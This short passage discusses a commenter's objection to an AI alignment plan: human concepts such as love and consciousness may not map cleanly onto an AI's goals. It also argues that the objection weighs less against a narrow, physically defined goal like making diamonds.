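A commenter on *The Plan* objects that love, humor and probably consciousness may be natural concepts for humans but less so for an AI. He adds that even if designers found these concepts, they couldn't simply connect them to the AI's goals and expect good results, because the way people's values develop as they learn and reflect seems to depend on how human minds work. This is a serious objection to giving an AI the whole of human values. It is weaker against a narrow goal such as making diamonds, because a diamond's carbon lattice explains its hardness, brilliance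 and much else, and people can identify a diamond by testing it, without reflecting very deeply.
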